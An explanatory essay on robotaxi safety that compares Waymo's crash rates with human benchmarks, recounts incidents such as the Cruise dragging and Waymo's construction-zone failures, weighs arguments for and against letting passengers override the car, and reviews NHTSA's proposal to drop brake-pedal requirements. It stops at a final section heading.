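The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference in individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time, and adjusts for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report. The IIHS figure covers a much wider area, including Oakland, and doesn't adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on either benchmark, 90 percent fewer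 on its own and about 76 percent fewer on the stricter IIHS one.

Some of the advantage comes from robotaxis driving to a customer with nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the car had occupants. Empty cars can't explain the whole gap, because crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82 percent in Waymo's data, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the seat.

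Human averages also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. They are the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries on its streets. But a sober, attentive passenger wondering whether she would drive better than the car needs a comparison with drivers like her, which the IIHS study doesn't provide.

Neither comparison covers freeways or snow, and neither applies to other companies' cars. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accordingly concluded only that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

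### Why deaths are the hardest outcome to compare

Human drivers in the United States have recently averaged about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so a driverless fleet could have a considerably higher death rate and still drive tens of millions of miles before anyone died.

To estimate how many miles a fleet needs, suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile. The probability of seeing none in *N* miles is then e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/*N*, a fleet would therefore have less than a 5 percent chance of driving *N* miles without a death. When a fleet has done so, statisticians call 3/*N* the 95 percent upper bound on its death rate.

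That bound falls to the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles when *N* is 3 divided by 0.000000012, or 250 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a slightly lower human rate that gave 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone.

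Fleets have since grown much faster than that example assumed. Waymo had driven 96 million miles by June 2025 and added about 175 million over the following year, so it can now cover 250 million miles in less than a year and a half. But that requirement assumes zero deaths. With one death, the 3 in the calculation becomes about 4.7 and the requirement rises to roughly 395 million miles. With two, the 3 becomes about 6.3 and the requirement rises to roughly 525 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 50 years at Waymo's recent pace.

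Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, but this is weak evidence that its cars are less likely than human drivers to have fatal crashes. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time.

By June 2026, the same human rate would have produced about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo had two, if the San Francisco and Tempe crashes were the only ones. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have two or fewer by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the difference is suggestive but just misses the usual 5 percent standard. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. It points instead to a simulation of past fatal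 crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran that simulation itself, and the simulation covers only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

### What the calculation leaves out

The two human rates used above differ partly because the national rate, 1.2, divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, while the IIHS rate, 2.2, counts each vehicle in a fatal crash, so a crash between two cars counts twice. The IIHS rate is the fairer benchmark because a robotaxi company reports every crash that involves one of its cars. Using it lowers the mileage required of a fleet with no deaths from 250 million to about 136 million.

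Road type also affects the result. The national average includes rural highways, where crashes happen at high speed. Waymo has driven mainly on city streets, and a fleet could have a lower rate than the national average just because it avoids those highways.

Accounting for fault is harder. The San Francisco death counts against Waymo in a tally of fatal crashes, although its car was empty and stationary. Leaving out such cases would give a better measure of the software, but only if researchers also left out human drivers who were blameless in fatal crashes. Otherwise, the, comparison would be biased in Waymo's favor. Police databases don't make it easy to identify those drivers.

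Waymo's 271 million miles also combine many software versions, and an update that fixes one fault can introduce another. Strictly, each new version starts with no miles of its own. Waymo argues that regulators and researchers have long pooled data from different versions of safety technology, and says it tests each release before using it. Pooling is reasonable when changes are gradual, but it gives less assurance after a major redesign or a move to new roads.

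The assumption that deaths occur independently may be the least realistic. Thousands of robotaxis can share a single fault and meet the same conditions on the same day, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver more likely to make it. A good record over many miles is weaker evidence against this kind of shared failure. Waymo had such a failure in 2026 on freeways, which both safety comparisons exclude.

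### The Cruise dragging

An earlier failure had already ended the robotaxi service run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane, as it was designed to do after such a crash. Staying where it was would have been safest, although pulling over is normally the safer way to reach a minimal risk condition. The robotaxi had no passengers, but a stop request from one would have done little, because the car was already trying to pull over. An immediate emergency stop could have held the car still if a passenger had understood what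 was happening in the few seconds before it moved.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and federal regulators later penalized the company for failing to report the dragging fully. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Elliot Slade's ride through a construction zone

In May 2026, Elliot Slade was about five minutes into a Waymo ride on Highway 101, heading back to San Francisco with his fiancé, when the car came to roadworks. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), the car tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones into the closed area and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and an officer shouted "Stop Waymo". The robotaxi then left the construction zone, took an exit and ended up in a residential neighborhood. Slade said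 he and his fiancé feared for their lives.

Unlike the Tesla drivers who never looked up, Slade recognized the danger as it unfolded. He described signs, lights and cones that made it clear to a person that the lane was closed. But he had no brake pedal, and the officer was shouting orders at a car whose occupants could not directly obey them.

Slade, like other Waymo passengers, could have requested a stop, but he did not describe doing so. A request might have ended the ride sooner, but software that had just treated a closed road as open would still have determined where the car stopped, possibly with road workers nearby. Slade took an Uber home that night and said a month later that he had ridden in a Waymo only once since.

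Records that Waymo filed with NHTSA list seven incidents of this kind on Bay Area roads in a single day that month. The incidents clustered because each car met the same sort of roadworks with the same software, and a simple count of miles does not show this clustering.

### The recall and California's freeway ban

Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in May. In June it issued the construction-zone recall described earlier, which covered about 3,800 vehicles. Recalls of this kind are usually software updates. The cars returned to freeways in July, and in August the company expanded its service across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego.

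The update did not solve the problem. Three Waymo cars later entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another, on Highway 280, tried to pass a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other American markets.

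Before it can return to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. It may keep operating on surface streets in the meantime. Waymo stressed that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, which is also why crash statistics gave little warning of the problem. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone adds to the miles recorded as safe, even though it endangered the workers in that lane.

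The failures on city streets in 2026 were more varied. FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection* reports that a Waymo ran a red light into moving traffic, where other drivers avoided it. Waymo said the signal looked heavily dimmed from the car's lane. In Austin, police said robotaxis had failed to follow officers' hand signals and had driven around barricades. The school district there released videos of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In San Antonio, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane, which led to a separate recall.

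### Passengers in stopped cars

About a week after the freeway ban, a Waymo with two passengers stopped on a rail crossing at Little Italy station in San Diego, and the gates came down around it. A security guard said that the passengers got out as soon as they saw the gates falling, and that the empty car then reversed through a gate, breaking the gate and the car's rear window. The Bosnian news site Mondo, citing the local station CBS 8, reports that nobody was hurt and that the transit agency was investigating why the car had stopped there.

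The passengers sensibly got out, which they could do because the car was standing still and they could open the doors. They did not need to know what had gone wrong with the software or take over the driving. They might also have been unhurt had they stayed, since the car did clear the track, but they had no way of knowing that it would, and waiting could have killed them.

Getting out is a worse option when the danger is outside the car. In the spring of 2026, a system failure in Wuhan, China, stopped many of the robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service in the middle of the road at about the same time. Passengers could open the doors, but some of the cars had stopped on elevated roads, where getting out meant stepping into moving traffic. Some passengers stayed inside and waited for help. A stop button was useless to them because the car had already stopped. They needed to drive it a short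 distance to the shoulder or have someone else do it. Because the failure affected the whole fleet, many of them were waiting for the same support staff.

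## The case for letting passengers override the car

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in cars that no human will ever drive, though these cars would still have to stop within the same distance as any other. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, points to a footnote in which the agency says it is "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to stop such a car. A month later, NHTSA (2026) exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from parts of eight safety standards, including the one on brakes, so it can now run a commercial service with cars that have no steering wheel or pedals.

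The brake proposal prompted several groups to argue for passenger control. According to Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026), Shaun Kildare of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety said there "needs to be a mechanism to say, 'I want off of this ride,'" before regulators remove controls. AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in the United States and Canada, wants to keep manual braking for passengers and emergency crews. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* objects that the plan relies on the software to stop the car if something goes wrong, and that a passenger may be unable to intervene.

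Some members of the public also want control. The title of *I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) comes from a comment by one of the 206 people in its online study. Only 14 of them wrote comments, and all 206 were imagining themselves as drivers of partly automated cars, so the study can't show how many robotaxi passengers want control.

These critics mainly want passengers to have a way to make the car stop, and none proposes a steering wheel in the back seat. Four arguments support giving passengers some control, but they don't all support the same amount.

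### Consent

Kildare's phrase about wanting off the ride suggests an argument about consent:

1. A person may refuse a serious risk to her own body, even if other people think the risk is worth taking.
2. Agreeing to a ride does not give up this right, because dangers can arise on the way that she had no reason to expect.
3. In a moving car, she can refuse a danger only if she can make the car stop.
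4. Therefore, she should be able to make the car stop.

The second premise is the most open to dispute, because a passenger who books a robotaxi knows that software will be driving. But a patient who agrees to an operation under local anesthetic can still tell the surgeon to stop halfway. Similarly, someone who accepts the ordinary risks of traffic hasn't agreed to be driven through a construction zone with the police in pursuit, as Elliot Slade was. A passenger's agreement may also be poorly informed. Cathy Chase, the president of Kildare's organization, told Axios that there are no "independent assurances that the technology is ready for primetime".

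Sidley explains that NHTSA's proposal would require the brake warning light to be visible from every seat, because passengers need it to make informed decisions about whether and how to use the car. The proposal doesn't settle what passengers can do with that information. A passenger who sees the light before setting off can get out, but if it comes on at 40 mph, she needs the car to stop first.

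The argument that passengers have a right to leave the car doesn't depend on their being right about the danger, just as a patient may refuse even a treatment that would have helped. Waymo's low injury rate is a good reason to stay in the car, but under this argument the passenger may still leave.

The main difficulty is that other people are also at risk and haven't consented to the passenger's decisions. The Transportation Trades Department (2026), a federation of transport unions, lists flaggers, line crews and emergency medical technicians among the workers who depend on vehicles behaving predictably. The unions were complaining about driverless cars, but these cars also become less predictable if passengers can stop them in moving traffic.

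A defender can reply that passengers have a right to escape a risk, but not to shift it onto someone else. A stop request fits this principle because the system still chooses a safe place to stop, just as a surgeon told to stop would close the wound first. An immediate emergency stop is harder to defend this way because the driver behind may have no time to react. Steering is harder still, because a passenger who turns the wheel chooses a new risk for everyone nearby.

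A robotaxi usually carries a single party and can often pull over within a minute or so, which makes it much easier to respect a passenger's change of mind than it is on a plane. Few people think it violates airline passengers' rights that they can't end a flight early, but a plane can't pull over, and diverting it would affect everyone else aboard.

### Knowledge

A second argument starts from what passengers can see:

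1. A car should respond to a danger that someone aboard has recognized.
2. Passengers sometimes recognize dangers that the software misses or misreads.
3. Some of these dangers are too close for the passenger to explain them to remote staff.
4. Therefore, passengers need a control that acts on the car directly.

There is good evidence for the second premise. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. The cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to recognize flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, according to the passages reproduced in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* quotes Morrison as saying that such scenes are "not rare or extreme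 'edge cases'". Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reports that Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its cars on public roads that same month, after one struggled in heavy smoke.

Most adults would recognize a fire or a flooded road without knowing anything about driving software. They can also understand a police officer who shouts an order that the car doesn't recognize. But seeing that the car is making a mistake is easier than knowing how to correct it. The passenger approaching the cones can tell at a glance that the lane is closed, but steering around the van beside her is much harder, especially if she was reading until a moment ago. What she knows is a much clearer reason to let her stop the car than to let her steer it.

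A passenger threatened by someone outside the car may not want it to stop. A man can trap a robotaxi by standing in front of it, because the software is designed not to hit pedestrians. The passenger may know that he has been following her, but the software detects only a person in the road. She has good reason to want to drive away, but she would be frightened and steering around someone at close range. Locked doors and a remote employee who can direct the car onto another path would be safer, if the employee answers quickly enough.

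Passengers will also see dangers that aren't there. Suppose a robotaxi makes a dangerous mistake on one ride in 10,000, and passengers notice 90 percent of these mistakes but also raise a false alarm on one ride in 1,000. Over 10,000 rides, they would raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be correct.

These figures are invented, but most alarms will be false whenever real mistakes are much rarer than passengers' misjudgments. With these numbers, acting on every alarm is still worthwhile if a correct one prevents more than about 11 times as much harm as a false one causes. A stop request could easily meet this standard, because needlessly pulling over on a quiet street takes little more than a minute. Steering probably couldn't, because a needless swerve can kill someone. An emergency stop falls in between, depending on the traffic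 behind.

NHTSA is also concerned, in a quote reported by Jalopnik, that manual controls could create a risk through "intentional or unintentional misuse" by a passenger. Designers can reduce accidental misuse, since a covered button is harder to press by mistake than a pedal on the floor. Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent, but a passenger can do less damage with a stop button than with a steering wheel.

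### Independence

Engineers often protect against failure by adding a second safeguard that is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. A passenger might serve this purpose:

1. When software makes a dangerous mistake, a second decision-maker can prevent the crash if it does not make the same mistake.
2. Passengers' mistakes have different causes from the software's.
3. Therefore, some crashes would not happen if passengers could intervene.

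Let *p* be the probability that the software makes a dangerous mistake on a ride, and *q* the probability that the passenger fails to catch it. The probability that both fail is *p* × *q*. If passengers catch 30 percent of the dangerous mistakes, *q* is 0.7, and the mistakes they catch do no harm.

The argument is most persuasive for faults that a whole fleet shares. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) also raise this risk in *Self-driving but guided by people*, a British study of public attitudes. If a thousand cars have the same fault, some of their passengers may still notice the danger. Remote staff are another safeguard, but a fleet-wide failure can overwhelm them, as the San Francisco power failure showed.

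But people often adopt a machine's mistakes as their own. Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* describes tourists who followed their navigation system into a bay in Queensland while trying to reach an island. People do this even when the evidence in front of them shows the system is wrong. The supervised Tesla crashes are a more serious warning, because those drivers had a duty to watch the road and still failed to intervene. A robotaxi passenger has no such duty, so *q* could be close to 1.

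Supporters reply that passengers would prevent some crashes as long as *q* is below 1. The passengers who got out of the Waymo on the San Diego rail crossing, for example, didn't assume that the car was right. Catching even one mistake in 20 would help, provided passengers caused less harm than they prevented.

That condition matters because *p* × *q* leaves out crashes that passengers cause when the software is driving correctly. If the software makes a dangerous mistake on one ride in 10,000, and every such mistake leads to a crash, a passenger who catches them all prevents only one crash in 10,000 rides. If her interventions cause crashes more often than that, she makes the car more dangerous overall. Her mistakes should rarely cause a crash if she can only request a stop, because the software still handles the traffic while it pulls over, but if she can take the steering wheel, they could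 easily cause as many crashes as she prevents.

The second decision-maker could also be another automated system. The Volvo that killed Elaine Herzberg had a separate emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off. Such a system reacts faster than a passenger and doesn't get distracted, so the independence argument supports having one at least as strongly as it supports a passenger override. However, smoke or glare might keep both its sensors and the main system's from detecting a danger that a passenger might notice by other means.

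### Accountability

Some people object to leaving decisions about life and death entirely to a machine, however well it performs. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Decisions that can kill people should respond to human reasons, and some human should be answerable for them.
2. If nobody in the car can change the software's decisions, these conditions are not met.
3. An override would let a human change the decisions.
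4. Therefore, passengers should have an override.

The idea behind this argument is "meaningful human control", a principle from the debate over autonomous weapons. It holds that humans should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them. Diplomats and campaigners widely endorsed the principle without agreeing on what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a philosophical account of it and extended that account to self-driving cars. They do not argue for passenger overrides, but their two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, are a good way to test one.

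Tracking means that the system's behavior changes with the relevant human reasons and the facts that matter to them. The philosophers illustrate failed tracking with software that seemed able to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Uber's software had a similar flaw, because it assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, even though the reason for not hitting someone is the same wherever she crosses.

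Tracing means that the system's behavior can be connected to at least one person who designed or uses it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A company that sells a system nobody properly understands would fail this condition, even if the system worked well.

An override can improve tracking in a particular case. If the software doesn't respond to the cones and the passenger stops the car, the car responds to a reason it would otherwise have missed. But this works only when she is watching, and her reasons may not be the relevant ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car should obey the traffic rules set by public authorities, and possibly not an individual driver's interpretation of them. A passenger who makes the car run a red light because she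 is late for a flight would weaken tracking.

Tracing is a bigger problem for the override, because most passengers don't know what the software can and can't do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that being "in the loop" is not enough for control, and neither is pressing a button by reflex when a light goes on. Passengers also lack the preparation of airline pilots, who can override a collision avoidance system but follow policies on when to do so, and who defer to the system by default in split-second emergencies.

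An override could even leave nobody answerable. The philosophers describe a case in which the programmers of a weapon understand its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who overestimate what it can do. Neither group meets the tracing condition. The same could happen if a robotaxi company relied on passengers to stop its cars and the passengers assumed the company had made this unnecessary.

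There are other ways to make a car respond to human reasons. Reed and colleagues favor "ethical goal functions", which are mathematical descriptions of how society expects vehicles to behave. Affected communities would have a say in these functions. Reed and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving bus service. They found broad support for protecting all road users equally and for not taking risks to save time or money. Workshop participants strongly favored always obeying traffic law, while survey respondents thought a vehicle should break a rule if that would reduce harm. Ethical goal functions could govern a car even if its passengers had no control over its driving.

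The passenger's wishes still matter despite public rules. If she is frightened and wants to get out, that is a human reason the car should respond to, and it would fail to track that reason if it drove on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that a healthcare robot should respond more to a user's distress than a shop robot would. This argument justifies letting her request a stop but not letting her drive, and the company would still have to answer for how the car stopped.

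### What a taxi passenger can do

Passengers in ordinary taxis already have this kind of limited control. They can choose the destination, suggest a route and tell the driver to stop. The driver then looks for a safe place to stop, or brakes at once if the passenger is shouting about something in the road. But passengers may not grab the wheel, even if they are better drivers, because two people fighting over the steering are more dangerous than either driving alone.

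This arrangement mostly satisfies the consent and knowledge arguments, because the passenger can leave the ride or warn the driver about a danger without having to control the car in traffic.

A robotaxi passenger with only a stop button has less influence over the ride than a taxi passenger, who can explain a problem to the driver. A driver who hears "That road is flooded" or "That man is following me, please drive on" can respond appropriately to either within seconds. The driver will also be hurt if the taxi crashes, which gives the passenger some assurance that he is trying to avoid it. These differences are a reason to make a robotaxi's stop button very dependable and to give passengers a quick way to report what they see, but they aren't a good reason to add a steering wheel.

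The taxi rule has an exception when the driver passes out, since nobody would blame the passenger for reaching across to steer. The closest equivalent is a robotaxi that has stopped working in a dangerous place, as some did on elevated roads in Wuhan. The software is no longer making decisions, so the passenger would not be overriding a better one. Moving the car to the shoulder at walking pace would also be much easier than taking over at speed. This is the clearest case for letting a passenger drive, although a remote employee could move the car instead if the connection still worked and someone was free to help.

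## The case against passenger override

A passenger can safely steer a stalled robotaxi to the shoulder only if she is awake, sober and able to drive. A robotaxi company can't assume that she is, since some people take taxis because they can't or shouldn't drive.

### Who is in the back seat

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep during a six-minute Waymo ride home in Los Angeles. A remote employee tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. He woke nearly an hour after the ride ended, as firefighters were opening the door. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* reports that Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and that, according to Austin officials, San Francisco had 250 in 2025. Only about 3 percent of the Austin calls required taking the passenger to a hospital.

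These are small numbers for a company that provides 400,000 rides a week across its cities. But they leave out passengers who woke up when the car arrived or when an employee spoke to them. Robotaxi companies don't publish figures on sleeping passengers, so outsiders don't know how common they are. The calls do show that companies can't count on a passenger being able to respond.

Drunk passengers are a harder problem than sleeping ones because they can still grab the steering wheel. Someone may take a robotaxi home from a bar because she isn't fit to drive, and manual controls would let her drive anyway.

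Before robotaxis were in general use, Sparrow and Howard (2017), two philosophers at Monash University, predicted in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that parents would send children to school alone in driverless cars and that adults would sleep, read or enjoy being drunk on the way. They also expected the cars to carry people whose disabilities prevent them from driving, which is one of the technology's main benefits. They cite an estimate that travel by people without licenses, elderly people and people with disabilities could increase total vehicle miles by up to 14 percent. A car that relied on its passengers to take over would be useless to many of these passengers.

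A sober adult with a license may not do much better. According to research that Sparrow and Howard cite, a person who has stopped watching the road needs at least 2 seconds to understand the situation again, and may need more than 30. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 27 meters in 2 seconds and 400 meters in 30. Even if the passenger needed only 2 seconds, looking up when the cones were 30 meters away would leave her almost at the cones by the time she understood what was happening. She may also be out of practice, since people who let cars drive them everywhere will gradually lose the skill of driving.

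Times Higher Education's *Kant is my co-driver* adds that many people instinctively demand an override for the moment when a crash is imminent, which is when humans perform worst, because they are panicking and have more information than they can process. A passenger who notices a problem from two blocks away has time to think, but she rarely needs to drive, because she can change the route or ask to get out.

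### Sparrow and Howard's argument

The main moral argument against passenger override is about the risk to people outside the car. Sparrow and Howard accept that people arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but think the right to put others at risk without their consent is much weaker. They think some such right must exist, because every driver endangers other people and society still allows driving.

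They explain this by saying that the public tolerates risks that are necessary for the benefits of travel but resents unnecessary ones. Drunk driving is the clearest example of an unnecessary risk, because the driver could take a taxi instead. They argue that once a car can drive itself more safely than a human can, a sober person who takes the wheel also endangers others unnecessarily and becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". They conclude that governments should eventually make human driving illegal, probably starting with a ban on manual controls in new cars or on manual driving in any car that can drive itself.

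The argument holds only if the software poses less risk to third parties than a human driver does. By the same reasoning, Sparrow and Howard hold that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers. On city streets, Waymo's cars have had 93 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the company's human benchmark, which is good evidence that they meet the condition there. It doesn't show that they meet it on freeways, which the comparison leaves out, or that other companies' cars meet it.

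The condition also doesn't specify which human drivers the software must be safer than. A few reckless drivers cause a large share of serious crashes, so a car can be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. If nine out of ten drivers each cause one injury crash per million miles and the tenth causes 11, the average is two. A car that causes 1.5 is then safer than average but 50 percent more dangerous than nine of the ten drivers.

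Sparrow and Howard say that a utilitarian, who judges a policy by its total consequences, would introduce this car at once because it reduces the total number of injuries. Someone who follows Kant in refusing to trade one person's safety for other people's benefit might wait until the car was safer than most drivers, or even the best. Sparrow and Howard side with the utilitarian on public policy because people would also die because of the delay. They expect the disagreement to matter only briefly, because they think engineers who can build a car safer than the average driver will soon build one safer than the best driver. A car with 80 percent fewer injury crashes than average, which is roughly what Waymo and the IIHS both found, would cause 0.4 injury crashes in this example, fewer than any of the ten drivers. However, careful drivers in real life may be safer than the nine in the example.

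One objection is that governments don't require speed limiters, even though these would also save many lives. Society seems willing to let drivers impose some avoidable risk in exchange for freedom. Sparrow and Howard reply that people see a speed limiter as taking something away from the car and self-driving as adding something, so they will have less sympathy for a driver who refuses to use self-driving. This reply predicts public opinion but doesn't show that the two cases differ morally. Still, the objection gives little support for letting robotaxi passengers override the car. A ban on driving would take a real pleasure from someone who loves it, but a passenger who has hired a car to drive her has already given up that pleasure for the trip.

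### Why average safety doesn't settle the question

Sparrow and Howard compare a human and a machine that drive the same miles, but a passenger with an override would drive only at moments she chose. The software could be five times safer than she is over a year and still be the worse driver during the few seconds when it is heading for a closed lane. Taking over in those seconds also differs from drunk driving, because she is trying to reduce the danger and has no safer way to make the trip.

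Opponents of override can answer that nobody can build a steering wheel that works only when the passenger is right. A company that installs a steering wheel has to accept every use of it, including by passengers who are drunk or have misread the scene. The fair comparison is therefore between passengers and software on all the occasions when passengers would intervene. Average crash rates can't provide this comparison, because those occasions include an unusually high share of the software's mistakes and of the passengers' false alarms.

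A passenger's false alarm can also endanger people outside the car. Sparrow and Howard note that most collisions in early trials of driverless cars happened when a car stopped and human drivers didn't expect it to. Waymo's low rate of being hit from behind suggests that this has become less of a problem when the software decides to stop, but a passenger who stamps on the brake may not have checked for traffic behind the car.

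### The proposal to remove the brake pedal

On June 26, 2026, NHTSA proposed amending Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 135, partly because of the danger of a passenger pressing a pedal. The standard has governed the brakes of American cars and light trucks since 1995. It currently requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake.

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* limits the change to vehicles that no human will ever drive. A robotaxi converted from an ordinary car, with its steering wheel and pedals still in place, would have to meet all the existing requirements. Automotive Testing Technology International gives the stopping distances, which would be the same for both kinds of vehicle:

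| | Car with manual controls | Car without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Main brakes | Foot pedal | On-board system |
| Parking brake | Hand or foot control | On-board system |
| Stop from 100 km/h (62 mph) with cold brakes | 70 meters or less | 70 meters or less |
| Stop from 100 km/h with hot brakes | 89 meters or less in at least one of two tries | 89 meters or less in at least one of two tries |
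| Where the stopping distance starts | When force reaches the pedal | When the system sends the electronic command |
| Parking brake on a 20 percent slope | Holds for five minutes | Holds for five minutes |

The on-board requirement rules out a car that can brake only when it receives a signal from outside. The proposal would also let any car use a parking brake that doesn't rely on friction, such as a mechanical lock on the drivetrain, but only if the brake stays engaged without power.

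NHTSA reasons that a brake pedal serves no purpose in a car without a driver. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, made the same point about steering wheels in July, when he said that in such a car "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls" (Transport Topics' *NHTSA considers ending steering wheel mandate for robotaxis*). NHTSA is also concerned that a passenger could misuse the pedal and interfere with the driving system, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At 40 mph, a child pressing the pedal could cause an emergency stop that the software had not planned, surprising the driver behind.

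The proposal doesn't require any way for a passenger to stop the car. NHTSA told Jalopnik that it expects companies to provide one if they remove the pedals, and that the method would probably vary by manufacturer. That expectation isn't binding, but Sidley reports that NHTSA plans to address passenger stops in the near term through its authority over safety defects, which lets it investigate cars and oversee recalls, and later through performance standards for automated driving. Crowell's list of the topics on which the agency particularly wanted comments includes the removal of manual brake controls, two definitions, the warning light and the parking brake, but not passenger stops.

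The amended standard would test whether a car can stop within 70 meters once the software commands it to, but not whether the software gives that command when a pedestrian steps out. NHTSA is developing separate requirements for that, so for now the amended standard would let companies remove the brake pedal without a federal test of whether the software brakes at the right time. This weakens the case against override, because Sparrow and Howard's argument applies only to software that is safer than a human driver.

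### The comments and the status of the rule

NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days, to August 26, at the request of the law firm Varnum (NHTSA, 2026). On the last day, the transport unions in the AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department asked the agency to withdraw the proposal (*TTD Urges NHTSA to Withdraw Proposed Rule That Would Remove Brake Requirements*, 2026).

AAMVA, the association of licensing officials, has asked NHTSA to set concrete rules for how a passenger's stop control and the car's own braking system would work together before it lets companies remove the pedals. It also argues that police and firefighters need manual controls to handle a vehicle in an emergency, especially one that has stopped working. The evidence about sleeping and drunk passengers doesn't apply to emergency crews, who are awake and trained. A control that only these crews could unlock might meet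 their need without giving passengers a pedal.

NHTSA had not issued a final rule removing the pedal requirement in July, although some news reports described the requirement as already gone. On September 4, the agency said it was still working on that change and other updates, and hoped to finish them in the coming months. It said existing standards remained in force until then.

### The Cybercab inquiry

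NHTSA made that statement when it announced an investigation of Tesla, which had begun selling rides in its two-seat Cybercab in Austin the day before. The agency said the car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026).

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable federal standard. NHTSA wants to see the technical data behind that claim, and to know whether Tesla reached it by deciding that some standards don't apply to a car without a driver. In a letter about Google's self-driving cars, NHTSA (2016) had already observed that the people who wrote its standards reasonably assumed every vehicle would have a steering wheel, pedals and a human driver, and that its usual tests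 might not work for a car that nobody inside could drive.

Tesla could have applied for an exemption instead, but WardsAuto reported that it had not. An applicant must show that its car is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, and can then sell at most 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. That limit would be a serious obstacle for Tesla, which plans to build millions of Cybercabs. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Zoox also certified its own robotaxi in 2022, spent about two years in a standoff with NHTSA, and then agreed to seek the exemption it received this summer.

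The inquiry concerns whether Tesla complies with the standards, so even a finding in Tesla's favor wouldn't show that the Cybercab drives better than its passengers. Unlike a Waymo, the Cybercab has no controls. The case for denying passengers any controls is nonetheless weaker for the Cybercab, because only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate.

### Why a stop button is different

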